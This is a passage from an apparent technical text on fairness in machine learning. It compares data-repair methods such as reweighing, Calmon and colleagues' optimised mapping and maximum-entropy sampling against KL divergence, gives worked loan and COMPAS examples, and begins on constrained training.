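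Other recent work questions whether all features should be made independent of the group. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that a single prediction task does not require this. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) points out that repairs aimed at demographic parity generally cannot guarantee causal fairness, which depends on how the group influences a decision. If the lender accepts the credit band as a legitimate reason for refusal, full repair removes differences that the lender would want to keep. The same paper describes OTClean, which aims for a causal definition of fairness and uses optimal transport to limit how far the repaired data depart from the original.

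## Finding the fair distribution closest to the original data

Reweighing, relabelling and feature repair are all designed to change the data as little as possible, but each uses a different measure of change. Comparing them requires a common measure of distortion, the distance between the repaired data and the original. Data repair then becomes the optimisation problem of finding the data set closest to the original among all those that are fair enough.

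### The closest data with independent labels

The usual measure is KL divergence. If p gives the share of each kind of record z in the original data and r its share in the repaired data, then

KL(p, r) = Σ p(z) ln(p(z)/r(z)).

This measures how much less probable an original record is under r than under p, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over all records. It is zero only if r and p are identical.

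Suppose for now that a record holds only a group and a label, and that fairness means independence between them. Every candidate for the repaired data is then a product s(a)t(y), where s gives the group shares and t the label shares. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p, s·t) = I(A; Y) + KL(p_A, s) + KL(p_Y, t),

where p_A and p_Y are the original group and label shares, known as the marginals. The first term, the mutual information between group and label, doesn't depend on s or t. The other two are never negative, and both vanish only if s and t equal the original marginals. The product of the original marginals is therefore the unique closest distribution, a standard result that *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* (2019) states for any number of variables. For the loan table the distance is

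0.36 ln(0.36/0.288) + 0.24 ln(0.24/0.312) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.192) + 0.28 ln(0.28/0.208) ≈ 0.044 nats.

The denominators are the shares that reweighing produces. Including the credit band again doesn't change the solution. Reweighing gives the same weight to everyone with the same group and label, so it doesn't change the mix of bands within each of those four cells, and any change to that mix would increase the distance. Kamiran and Calders' counting rule therefore gives the exact optimum for this problem.

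A different measure can favour a different repair. Total variation distance is the share of the probability that has to move, which is 14.4% for reweighing. If the lender instead approved 120 more members of group 0 and demoted nobody, only 12% would move, but the KL divergence would rise to 0.074. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence also changes the result. The independent distribution that minimises KL(repaired, original) has 61.0% of applicants in group 1 and 47.9% approved, instead of 60% and 48%.

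KL divergence is also very sensitive to empty cells. Relabelling left the loan data with no approved low-band members of group 1, although the officers had approved 36. The repaired distribution gives those 36 records zero probability, so KL(original, repaired) is infinite, whereas KL(repaired, original) is only 0.10.

### A limit on the change to each person

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, set up a more general problem. Their repair is a randomised mapping. For each combination of group, features and label, it gives the probability of every possible repaired record (X̃, Ỹ). The group itself stays as it was. The optimiser chooses these probabilities to minimise the distance between the distributions of (X̃, Ỹ) and (X, Y), subject to two kinds of constraint:

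1. For any two groups a and b and either label y, |Pr(Ỹ = y | A = a)/Pr(Ỹ = y | A = b) − 1| ≤ ε.
2. For every kind of original record, the expected penalty E[δ((x, y), (X̃, Ỹ)) | A = a, X = x, Y = y] is at most c.

The first constraint controls discrimination in the labels. In the second, the penalty function δ measures how bad it is to turn one record into another, and the limit c can vary between kinds of record. Calmon and colleagues apply this limit to each kind of record separately because an average over the whole population could hide very large changes to a few unusual people.

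Without the second constraint, the developer could replace each person's record with a random draw from the whole data set. The repaired labels would be independent of the group, and the distance would be zero because the overall distribution of features and labels would be unchanged. In the loan data, an approved high-band applicant's record would have a 39.6% chance of being replaced with that of a refused low-band applicant.

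This solution achieves zero distance because the objective leaves out the group. Measured on bands and labels alone, reweighing has a distance of 0.004. When the group is included, the distance is 0.044 for reweighing and 0.090 for the random draw. KL figures from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same variables.

The problem is convex under mild conditions, so any local minimum is also a global one and a standard solver can find it. The repaired distribution and the expected penalty are both weighted sums of the mapping's probabilities, and KL divergence is a convex function of the repaired distribution. The ratio constraint is a set of linear inequalities of the form Pr(Ỹ = y | A = a) ≤ (1 + ε) Pr(Ỹ = y | A = b).

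However, a solution may not exist. Suppose the lender permits only one change, from refusal to approval, at a penalty of 1, and sets c = 0.25. The mapping can then approve at most a quarter of the people the officers refused, which would raise group 0's approval rate from 30% to 47.5%. Group 1 stays at 60%. Group 0's refusal rate of 52.5% is still 1.31 times group 1's 40%, so there is no solution for any ε below 0.31. Reaching ε = 0.1 requires c to be at least 0.37 and changes 104 refusals to approvals.

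### From the sample to new cases

The optimiser chooses the mapping using the frequencies in the sample. Calmon and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, when the same mapping is applied to the true population, discrimination exceeds its limit and the distance exceeds its optimised value by at most a term of order √(log(n/β)/n), where n is the number of records. The constants depend on the number of kinds of record and the frequency of the rarest combination of group and label. The limit on each person's distortion holds for any population without this extra term, because it depends only on the mapping.

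The constants in the bound are large. For the loan data, with eight kinds of record and repaired approval rates of 48%, the formula in the proof requires about 630,000 applicants to keep the extra discrimination below roughly 0.05 with 95% confidence. With 1,000 applicants, the proof's conditions don't hold. The bound is a worst case, and the lender would learn far more by applying the mapping to fresh records and comparing the approval rates.

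New applicants have no label yet, so a reduced mapping changes only their features. This mapping averages over the labels that people with the same group and features received in the past, and it requires the applicant's group as an input. If the finished model cannot use the group, the mapping must meet a further condition for the discrimination guarantee to hold.

### The recidivism data

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published after investigating COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. The label is 1 if the person reoffended, so here the favourable label is 0. The features are age category, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge, and the groups combine race and sex.

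Moving a person to the next category of age or prior crimes carried a penalty of 1. Changing the severity of the charge or erasing a recorded reoffence carried a penalty of 2. Adding a reoffence or moving a person by more than one category of age or prior crimes carried a penalty of 10,000, which practically ruled out such changes.

With c = 0.25, the problem had no solution once ε fell to around 0.2, and the original data already met the fairness constraint when ε was above 0.59. For their main results, Calmon and colleagues relaxed c to 0.5 and set ε = 0.1. The KL divergence was 0.021 nats, and the recorded reoffending rates changed as follows.

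| Group | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The men's new rate is 1.10 times that of white women, so the optimiser stopped as soon as it met the limit. Because it could add almost no reoffences, it had to erase them. It left most records of young Black men with a recorded reoffence unchanged. In the rest, it erased the reoffence or moved the person into the 25–45 age category. As a side effect, recorded reoffending rose among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes, because some younger men who had reoffended now counted as middle-aged.

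The published penalties don't quite fit these results. Lowering the rate from 59.3% to 40.4% requires erasing at least 32% of Black men's recorded reoffences, but a penalty of 2 and a limit of 0.5 allow at most 25%. A penalty of 1 would fit and also explain why the problem stopped having solutions near ε = 0.2 under the tighter limit.

The recidivism figures describe the repaired labels. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the conference version of the paper, Calmon, Wei and colleagues also trained logistic regression and random forests on repaired data. Discrimination in the predictions fell close to the targets of 0.05 and 0.1 on both COMPAS and Adult, but the models lost some accuracy. On COMPAS, the loss was greater than with Zemel and colleagues' learned representations, perhaps because those can use new features, whereas the mapping must produce records of the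 original kind. On Adult, the learned representations at their recommended settings reduced discrimination only a little. Calmon and colleagues don't claim their method is better, since different settings would give different trade-offs.

### Maximum entropy for larger data sets

The mapping needs variables for every possible record, and 20 yes-or-no attributes allow over a million records. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, avoid this by learning a distribution that a few numbers can describe. The developer then draws synthetic records from this distribution and trains the model on them.

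Celis and colleagues start from a prior distribution, q = C·u + (1 − C)·w, where u gives every possible record the same probability and w is a reweighted version of the data. When the fairness target τ is 1, the weights give both groups the same share of favourable labels, as in ordinary reweighing, but unlike ordinary reweighing they also give both groups the same total weight. The uniform part gives every possible record some probability, including combinations of attributes that nobody in the sample has. Both parts are fair, and Celis and colleagues prove that the mixture is too.

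The developer also chooses a marginal vector θ, which fixes the average of each attribute. Setting the entry for sex to 0.5, for instance, makes half of the synthetic people women. The method then finds the distribution p* that is closest to the prior among those with these averages:

minimise Σ p(α) ln(p(α)/q(α)) subject to Σ α p(α) = θ,

where α is a record written as a string of zeros and ones.

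This still has one variable per possible record, but the equivalent dual problem has only one per attribute. The solution always has the form

p*(α) ∝ q(α) exp(λ₁α₁ + … + λ_dα_d),

so it is enough to find the d multipliers λ. They minimise ln Σ q(α) exp(⟨α − θ, λ⟩). The sum runs over all 2^d possible records, but the uniform part factors into a product with one term per attribute, and the reweighted part involves only records that occur in the data. The computing time therefore grows polynomially with the number of attributes.

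For the loan data, we set C = 0.5 and τ = 1, keep the original averages of 53.2% in the high band and 48% approved, and make the groups equal in size. The multipliers are about 0.12 for the high band, −0.07 for approval and −0.015 for group 1. The approval rates are then 47.9% in group 1 and 48.1% in group 0, which gives a statistical rate of 0.996. The rate isn't exactly 1 because the band is related to both group and approval, so its multiplier makes them slightly dependent. The multipliers for group and approval cannot create this dependence.

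The synthetic data lie 0.14 nats from the original, compared with 0.044 for reweighing. Part of the difference comes from equalising the group sizes, but most comes from the uniform half of the prior, which weakens the relationship between credit band and approval. In the synthetic data, 61% of high-band applicants are approved instead of 77%. The method minimises the distance to the prior, which need not be close to the original data.

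### What the theorem covers

Celis and colleagues prove that p* has a statistical rate of at least

τ′ = τ − 4δ(1 + τ)/(C + 4δ).

Here δ is the largest difference between p* and the prior in the share of people who are in a given group and have the label in question. The less the averages shift p* from its fair prior, the stronger the guarantee. In the loan example, δ is 0.0054 and the guaranteed rate is 0.92.

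On real data the bound can be very loose. With groups defined by sex, the bound was 0.23 on Adult, where the measured rate was 0.97, and 0.85 on COMPAS, where the measured rate was 0.98.

The theorem covers only the labels in the synthetic data, not the predictions of a classifier trained on them. In the synthetic loan records, most high-band applicants in both groups are still approved and most low-band applicants are still refused. The most accurate rule is therefore the same as before, and its statistical rate on real applicants is still 0.40.

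Celis and colleagues measured the classifier's statistical rate instead. They drew 10,000 records from each distribution, trained a decision tree on them and tested it on original records they had set aside. Each entry below gives the KL divergence from the original data, the classifier's statistical rate and its accuracy. The COMPAS columns use a version of the data with only 144 possible records.

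| Training data | Adult, by sex | COMPAS, by sex | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 0.36 / 80% | 0 / 0.72 / 66% | 0 / 0.75 / 66% |
| Group sizes balanced, labels ignored | 0.08 / 0.36 / 80% | 0.24 / 0.72 / 66% | 0.03 / 0.75 / 66% |
| Reweighing | 0.22 / 0.85 / 78% | 0.14 / 0.93 / 66% | 0.02 / 0.96 / 65% |
| Calmon and colleagues | 0.16 / 0.97 / 77% | 0.02 / 0.93 / 66% | 0.02 / 0.85 / 58% |
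| Prior alone | 1.23 / 0.96 / 75% | 0.57 / 0.96 / 65% | 0.36 / 0.95 / 64% |
| Maximum entropy, reweighted averages | 0.24 / 0.95 / 77% | 0.35 / 0.95 / 64% | 0.13 / 0.96 / 65% |
| Maximum entropy, original averages | 0.24 / 0.96 / 76% | 0.37 / 0.96 / 65% | 0.13 / 0.94 / 65% |

The maximum entropy method produced fair classifiers in all three tests and lost at most four points of accuracy. Its clearest advantage over reweighing was on Adult, where reweighing brought the rate to 0.97 in the labels but only to 0.85 in the classifier's predictions. On COMPAS the two methods did about equally well.

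A larger version of COMPAS has 19 attributes and about 140 billion possible records, too many for Calmon and colleagues' method to handle. The maximum entropy method took 40 seconds on this dataset. With reweighted averages, the labels had a statistical rate of 0.98 by sex, but the classifier's rate was only 0.88, compared with 0.79 for reweighing.

Synthetic records also let the data owner avoid releasing the originals. Celis and colleagues count this as a gain in privacy, but they offer no formal guarantee. Because w assigns probability only to real records, the synthetic data can contain exact copies of them.

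### What a distance leaves out

Closeness to the original data is a poor guide to accuracy. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and Calmon and colleagues' method both produce data with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original, but the classifiers trained on them are 65% and 58% accurate. Maximum entropy produces data more than six times as far away, and the classifier trained on it is also 65% accurate. KL divergence includes every change in frequency, even changes that don't affect which label is more common for a given kind of person.

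The measured distances are also hard to trust. In theory, no distribution with independent labels is closer to the original data than the reweighted data. For Adult, the 19.5-point label gap that Oldfield and colleagues found and a statistical rate of 0.36 imply a distance of about 0.025 nats for reweighing, but the table lists 0.22. Celis and colleagues worked from samples and, to avoid an infinite result, gave each record type missing from a data set a probability of about one in ten million. Sampling and the assigned probability can both inflate the distance, though it isn't clear that they explain the whole excess. For the relabelled loan data, raising the assigned probability from one in ten million to one in ten thousand lowers the distance from 0.78 to 0.34.

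KL divergence also does not account for what the categories mean. If the frequencies are the same, moving someone from the low credit band to the middle one counts the same as moving them to the high one. The earthmover distance accounts for how far values move, but someone still has to decide how many years of age should count as much as one prior conviction.

Calmon and colleagues' method builds these decisions into its penalties, which shape the outcome. The recidivism repair erased reoffences but never added any, because adding one carried a penalty of 10,000. A lender that set a similar penalty on turning approvals into refusals would have to make more loans. The conference version used different limits for the two races, 0.4 for Black defendants and 0.3 for white ones, which allowed larger changes to Black defendants' records.

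Calmon and colleagues say they chose their penalties for demonstration and leave the choice to the practitioner. They want domain experts and the people affected to help set the discrimination limit. They also warn that aiming for the original overall rate of favourable labels may perpetuate a bias in the data. The same concern applies to minimising distance in general, because if prejudice has shaped the records, staying close to them preserves some of its effects.

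### How much fairness each unit of distortion buys

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, study the trade-off between discrimination and distortion. They use "distortion" differently, to mean the average loss of the final predictions measured against the recorded outcomes. The classifier is fixed, and a pre-processor that has access to each person's group changes the features before they reach the classifier. They prove that the least achievable discrimination is a convex function of the permitted distortion and keeps falling as more distortion is permitted, until it reaches zero.

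A developer can always toss a coin to choose between two pre-processors. The result has the average of their distortions and at most the average of their discrimination, so the best achievable curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The first reductions in discrimination therefore add no more distortion than later reductions of the same size. With the lender's rule and the demographic parity gap, the curve is a straight line. Each point off the gap adds 0.3 points of error, from 19.6% error at a 42-point gap to 32.2% at zero.

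### Asking for a fair classifier instead of fair labels

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) call a distribution ideal if the most accurate classifier on it is exactly fair, and remains so however a user weights false positives against false negatives. They look for the ideal distribution closest to the original data.

Finding the closest ideal distribution is intractable in general, so they assume that the features follow a known family such as the normal distribution. For a single feature, such as an exact credit score, the data are ideal for equal opportunity if and only if three things match across the groups:

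1. the ratio of favourable to unfavourable labels;
2. the difference between the average scores of approved and refused people, in units of the approved people's standard deviation;
3. the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Sharma and colleagues describe their method as a second stage that adjusts the features after reweighing has handled the labels. The problem is convex if only the disadvantaged group's features change, but not if both groups' features may change. In the nonconvex case, for a single feature, they search over one scaling parameter instead.

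They also show that a classifier optimal for the ideal distribution has an equal opportunity gap of at most √(8·KL) on the original population, where KL is the distance from the repaired distribution to the original. The bound guarantees a small gap only when this distance is very small. A distance of 0.044 nats guarantees a gap of at most about 59 points, and guaranteeing 5 points would require a distance of about 0.0003 nats.

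In their main test with real data, Sharma and colleagues predicted people's occupations from short biographies that the language model Llama 2 had converted into numerical features. Adjusting the features reduced the differences in true positive rates between men and women, while accuracy stayed between 77% and 79%, about the same as with the other adjustment methods they tried. Real features may not be normally distributed, and with a finite sample the fairness is only approximate. Sharma and colleagues also propose building their conditions into the training of generative models so that the synthetic data is fair from the start, but they leave that to future work.

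## When fair training data do and do not give fair predictions

Reweighing gives both groups of loan applicants the same share of favourable labels, 48%, but it doesn't change the most accurate rule. In the reweighed data, approvals make up 67.5% of group 1's high band and 86.6% of group 0's. In the low band, the shares are 13.3% and 23.5%. A learner that minimises weighted error approves an applicant when this share exceeds 50%, so it still approves the high band and refuses the low band. Among new applicants, the gap in approval rates between the groups is still 42 points.

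The gap persists because the learner predicts from features, and the groups still have different features. Equalizing overall approval rates changes the predictions only if the approval share for some kind of applicant crosses 50%. The officers refused 252 members of group 0's low band and approved 36, so approved records would need at least seven times the weight of refused ones to change the prediction for that band. Reweighing gives them only about 2.2 times the weight.

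Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) point out in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that a model trained on repaired data can still treat groups differently when it is applied to records that have not been repaired, even if the repair makes the features and the label jointly independent of the group.

They then ask which training data would lead an ordinary learner to the most accurate classifier within a given disparity limit. For demographic parity, the developer multiplies the number of approved records in group a by 1 − H_a and the number of refused records by H_a, where H_a is the threshold that the fair classifier applies to the group's probability of approval. In the loan data, the thresholds are 12.5% for group 0 and 75% for group 1. After resampling, 75% of the records in group 0 and 33% of those in group 1 are approvals.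 The training data that lead to equal predictions therefore have a 42-point gap in approval rates, in the opposite direction from the original gap.

At these thresholds, approving and rejecting score equally well for the learner in group 0's low band, and it has to approve 168 of the band's 288 members at random to reach parity. The theorem avoids such ties by assuming that the probability of approval varies continuously, as it might with an exact credit score. In practice the right factors are unknown, so Zeng and colleagues resample, train a model, estimate its disparity and adjust the factors, repeating these steps until the disparity meets the limit.

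### Conditions for a model that may use the group

A group's approval rate under a model is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ Pr(Ŷ = 1 | X̃ = x, A = a) Pr(X̃ = x | A = a),

where the sum runs over all kinds of repaired features x. The same identity holds for the repaired label Ỹ. The predictions therefore have the same gap as the repaired labels if both factors match. Calmon and colleagues rely on this argument for models that may use the group, and it needs two conditions:

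1. Within each group, new applicants' features have the same distribution as in the repaired training data.
2. For each combination of group and features, the model approves people at the rate found in the repaired data.

If the model's rates differ from the repaired rates by at most η on average within each group, the gap in its predictions differs from the gap in the repaired labels by at most 2η.

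An ordinary classifier doesn't meet the second condition, because it predicts the more likely label. Where the repaired approval rate is 68.6%, it approves everyone, but the condition requires it to approve 68.6% of people, for instance by lottery. The difference is large in the loan data. Both repairs below reduce the label gap to zero. The entries give the gap in predictions for new applicants, in percentage points.

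| How the model decides | Reweighed data | Relabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Approves at the repaired rate for the group and band | 10 | 0 |
| Approves at the repaired rate for the band alone | 23 | 24 |
| Approves whenever the repaired rate exceeds 50% | 42 | 42 |

Relabelling doesn't change the features, so new applicants meet the first condition, and approving them at the repaired rates closes the gap. Reweighing puts 64% of group 1's weight in the high band, compared with 70% of its actual applicants. For group 0, the figures are 39% and 28%. New applicants aren't weighted, so a gap of 10 points remains even under the lottery.

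Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that using a person's group in a model may count as disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. They defend this use as a way to reduce the disparate impact of the model's decisions.

### Conditions for a model that cannot use the group

A model that uses only the repaired features has to average over the groups. In the relabelled data, the approval rate in the high band is 68.6% for group 1 and 100% for group 0, or 75.2% overall. In the low band, the overall rate is 17.1%. The share of members in the high band is 42 points higher in group 1 than in group 0, so approving at these overall rates produces a gap of 0.42 × (75.2 − 17.1) ≈ 24 points between the groups.

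The label guarantee still carries over if the group affects the repaired label only through the repaired features, which Calmon and colleagues write as A → X̃ → Ỹ. This means that both groups have the same approval rate among people with the same repaired features. The first condition above still applies, and the model must reproduce the approval rate for each combination of repaired features.

When the credit band is the only feature, this requirement leaves two ways to close the label gap. The gap equals the difference between the groups' shares in the high band times the difference between the two bands' approval rates, so either both groups must have the same share in the high band or the band must be useless for predicting the label. With several features there are other ways, because differences in some can offset differences in others.

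The chain also makes the repair problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted. Consider two extreme repairs that satisfy the chain:

- The first puts group 1 in the high band and group 0 in the low band, and approves the high band.
- The second puts group 1 in the low band and group 0 in the high band, and approves the low band.

In each repair, the band alone determines the label. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each person to choose between the two repairs. Each band then contains members of both groups, with everyone in group 1 approved and everyone in group 0 refused. The label now depends on group as well as band, so the average of the two repairs breaks the chain. This difficulty appears in the optimisation as a product of two unknowns: the probability of the repaired features given the original record, and the probability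 of the repaired label given the repaired features. The problem is convex in either one if the other is fixed.

Calmon and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first changes only the features and keeps the original relationship between features and label. For the same repaired features, no other relationship would bring the repaired distribution closer to the original. The lender can also keep a model trained on the original data. However, there may then be no repair that meets both the fairness and distortion limits.

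In the loan data, the officers approved 76.7% of the high band and 15.4% of the low band. To cut the label gap to 10 points, this approach must bring the groups' shares in the high band within 16 points of each other. An ordinary classifier that approves the whole high band would then have a gap of 16 points instead of 10.

The second approach alternates between the two unknowns, fixing one and solving for the other. The distance to the original data never increases from one round to the next, but the search can stop at a local minimum.

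### Releasing data to unknown users

A data owner who publishes repaired records may not know which models other people will train on them. Making all the features jointly independent of the group covers every such model, but Sohn and colleagues argue that it asks for more than fair predictions need. They measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of the other:

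ρ(X, A) = sup corr(f(X), g(A)).

It is zero only if the variables are independent. For two yes-or-no variables it equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.41 for credit band and group in the loan data.

A prediction u(X) is a function of the features, so ρ(u(X), A) cannot exceed ρ(X, A), but it can be zero even when ρ(X, A) is not. Suppose the groups are men and women, and each record includes the applicant's title (Mr. or Ms.). The features then reveal the group completely and ρ(X, A) = 1, but a model that ignores the title may still approve both groups at the same rate. Limiting ρ(X, A) is therefore stricter than limiting ρ(u(X), A). The inequality doesn't show how much the stricter limit reduces accuracy, which depends on the data.

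Sohn and colleagues therefore train the repair together with an upstream model that stands in for the users' models. The upstream model is trained only to predict the repaired labels and never receives the group as an input. The repair minimises the upstream model's loss plus λ times the correlation between that model's predictions and the group, while keeping the features within an average distance δ_X of the originals and the labels within δ_Y.

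Their theory of downstream models, the ones that users train, makes four main assumptions:

1. The upstream model's class includes the user's class. A large neural network can approximately satisfy this for many kinds of model.
2. The user's model minimises expected loss on the repaired data, with the same loss function as the upstream model.
3. The loss and the relevant models are Lipschitz, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple.
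4. New records come from the same population and pass through the same feature transformation.

Under these assumptions, the user's loss on the repaired data exceeds the upstream model's by at most

C = 2Mδ_Y + M(M_k + M̃)δ_X + Δ_L.

Here M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, M_k is the Lipschitz constant of the user's model when trained on the original data, and M̃ is the Lipschitz constant of the best upstream model for predicting the original labels from the repaired features. Δ_L is how much more loss the user's model has than the upstream model when both are trained on the original data. If the user measures loss against the original labels, the 2 becomes a 3.

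The fairness result, which assumes yes-or-no predictions, compares a user's model trained on repaired data with the same kind of model trained on the original data. Its correlation with the group falls by at least

G − Δ_F − d − C/λ,

where G is the fall for the upstream model, and Δ_F is how much higher the upstream model's correlation was than the user's on the original data. The term d = √(2 − 2ρ) measures disagreement, with ρ the correlation between the two models' predictions on the repaired data. A positive result guarantees that the user's model becomes fairer, but it doesn't guarantee any particular gap.

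The bound is hard to meet. In the loan data, G cannot exceed 0.41, the lender's original correlation. Even if Δ_F and C/λ were zero, d would have to be below 0.41. With approval rates near 50%, the two models could then disagree on at most about 4% of applicants.

Sohn and colleagues' simpler sufficient condition replaces d with the sum of each model's distance from the repaired label, so it also requires labels that are almost perfectly predictable. The lender's rule has a correlation of only 0.61 with the officers' decisions, which gives a distance of 0.88 for one model alone. For difficult prediction tasks, Sohn and colleagues recommend increasing λ or repairing the labels too. Repairing the labels can make them easier to predict but reduces accuracy on the original labels.

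Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, they repaired photographs from CelebA, a collection of face images, to reduce violations of equalized odds between men and women in predicting blond hair. They then trained a smaller network than the upstream one on the repaired images. This lowered the smaller network's violation score by 0.23, from 0.34 with the original images. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 0.981 to 0.973. Another repair, trained against a fixed upstream model, lowered the upstream violation by 0.19 but produced almost no average improvement in the smaller network, so a repair that works for one model may not work for another.

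Under the theory, users may build new features from the repaired ones as long as the resulting model still belongs to the upstream class, but they may not add outside data, such as an applicant's neighbourhood.

Sohn and colleagues also claim that pre-processing enforces fairness regardless of the user's intent. Their theorems don't support this for their own method, because they apply only to models trained to minimise loss. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a malicious user, who may choose any classifier, from an accuracy-driven user, who chooses the most accurate one. If the repaired records still include people's titles, a malicious user can approve only people called "Mr". Only joint independence between the features and the protected attribute rules this out.

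### No representation is fair for every population

Even joint independence holds only for a particular population. Lechner and colleagues call the search for representations that guarantee fairness across different tasks "basically a futile effort". For demographic parity, they argue that any rule that approves some people and refuses others must approve some members of one group and refuse some members of the other. In a population made up only of those people, the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points. The lender could face this at a branch where, after repair, every applicant from group 1 falls in the high band and every applicant from group 0 falls in the low band.

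This is a worst case, and a repair can still help when the population changes slightly. Suppose the lender moves each low-band member of group 0 to the high band with probability 7/12, which closes the gap for current applicants. If the share of group 0 that is in the high band before the repair then falls from 28% to 20%, the gap rises to 3.3 points, compared with 50 points without the repair.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch where the ratio of one group's applicants to the other's differs from the ratio in the training data. But their definition of the demographic parity gap compares approval rates within each group, so the gap depends on the kinds of people who apply from each group, not on how many apply. They accept that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the population and that population stays fixed.

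Accuracy is still limited in that case. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their shares of favourable labels. If a model approves a share r of each group in the loan data, its error rate is at least |0.6 − r| in group 1 and |0.3 − r| in group 0. These add up to at least 30 points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. The lender's full feature repair gives error rates of 22% and 47.5%, well above the minimum, because the credit band predicts the label imperfectly. The bound applies to every such classifier, including those from constrained training, so it isn't a reason to avoid data repair in particular.

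### Equalized odds ties a representation to its label

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds depends on the label, and a user who predicts loan repayment uses a different label from one who predicts fraud.

Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks on the same population, where the groups have unequal shares of favourable labels in at least one task. Leaving aside labels that are identical or exact opposites, they prove that no representation can do both of the following:

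1. allow perfect prediction in both tasks;
2. ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both.

The proof sorts people into four types by their repayment and fraud labels. If the representation allows perfect prediction of both labels, someone could also use each perfect predictor as a classifier for the other task. If both predictors satisfy equalized odds when used this way, the ratios between the four types must be the same in both groups. The groups must then have the same share of favourable labels in each task, which contradicts the starting assumption.

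Real tasks rarely allow perfect prediction, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the violations must be when accuracy is lower. It still fits the modest improvement that Madras and colleagues found when they reused one representation for ten new labels.

*Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more positive result for unknown tasks. A representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness measures when the known conflicts between them disappear, as they do when the groups have equal shares of favourable labels. Otherwise it can satisfy them approximately, though the approximation may be loose if the shares differ a lot. In the loan data, a model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40% in both groups satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of 15 points.

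### Certifying a representation from a sample

For a fixed population, a data owner can calculate a limit on the demographic parity gap that any user, even a malicious one, can produce from the repaired data. The largest gap any classifier can produce equals the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of repaired features. To certify a limit, the owner needs an upper bound on this distance, which a standard concentration inequality provides if the repaired features take few possible values.

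Suppose there are k possible values and the owner tests the representation on fresh records, n₁ from group 1 and n₀ from group 0. With probability at least 1 − β, the population distance exceeds the distance in the sample by at most m₁ + m₀, where

m_a = √(ln(2(2^k − 2)/β)/(2n_a)).

With two repaired bands, 600 and 400 fresh records, and 95% confidence, the margin is about 13 points. If the test records show no gap, the owner can certify that no user's gap will exceed 13 points. The earlier margin for the lender's lottery, about 4 points, is narrower because it relies on a normal approximation and on the known lottery probabilities.

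The margin grows quickly with the number of values. With 100 values it is about 55 points, and reducing it to 5 would take roughly 120,000 records. A coarse representation is therefore much easier to certify, but it discards information that a user might need for accurate predictions. Like the repair, the certificate covers only users who add neither the group nor a proxy for it.

A certificate for equal opportunity also needs labels, and it can use only the records with a favourable label. If the fresh sample has the same proportions as the loan data, there are 360 such records in group 1 and 120 in group 0. The margin for two bands then rises from 13 points to 21. The certificate is valid only for that label.

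## Constraining the learner during training

In constrained training, the learner works with the original loan records and solves

minimise Pr(h(X) ≠ Y) over h in H, subject to |Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 0)| ≤ ε,

where H is the family of classifiers it may choose from, such as linear rules or decision trees, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. Other fairness measures replace the approval rates with true or false positive rates. The limit applies to the model's predictions, so the learner cannot meet it the way reweighing did, with equal labels and a 42-point gap in the predictions.

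### Why approval rates are hard to optimise

Most models learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The gap in approval rates between groups rarely provides such a direction, because it is a step function of the parameters, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 630, and no applicant scored between 630 and 640. Raising the threshold to 635 changes nobody's decision, so the gap stays the same. Raising it past 640 changes several decisions at once, and the gap jumps. The gap is also non-convex, so a solver can get stuck at a local minimum.

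Classification error is a step function too, but logistic loss is a good substitute for it. Suitably scaled, logistic loss is never smaller than the error, so a low loss guarantees a low error. The gap is harder to replace because it subtracts one rate from another. A smooth function that stays above it has to overestimate approvals in one group and underestimate them in the other. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined a method that combines upper and lower bounds of this kind. On a small synthetic data set, when the method's two limits were set equal, it had no solution for any value up to 1.13, although a real gap can never exceed 1.

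### Smooth proxies and penalties

The best-known proxy comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. They replace the gap with the covariance between a person's group and their score d(x), the signed distance from the decision boundary, and require

−c ≤ (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

For a linear model this constraint is convex, so a standard solver can solve the training problem, and the trained model doesn't need group membership as an input. Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimising the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of its unconstrained minimum. This version suits an employer who has to show that no less discriminatory rule would meet a business need.

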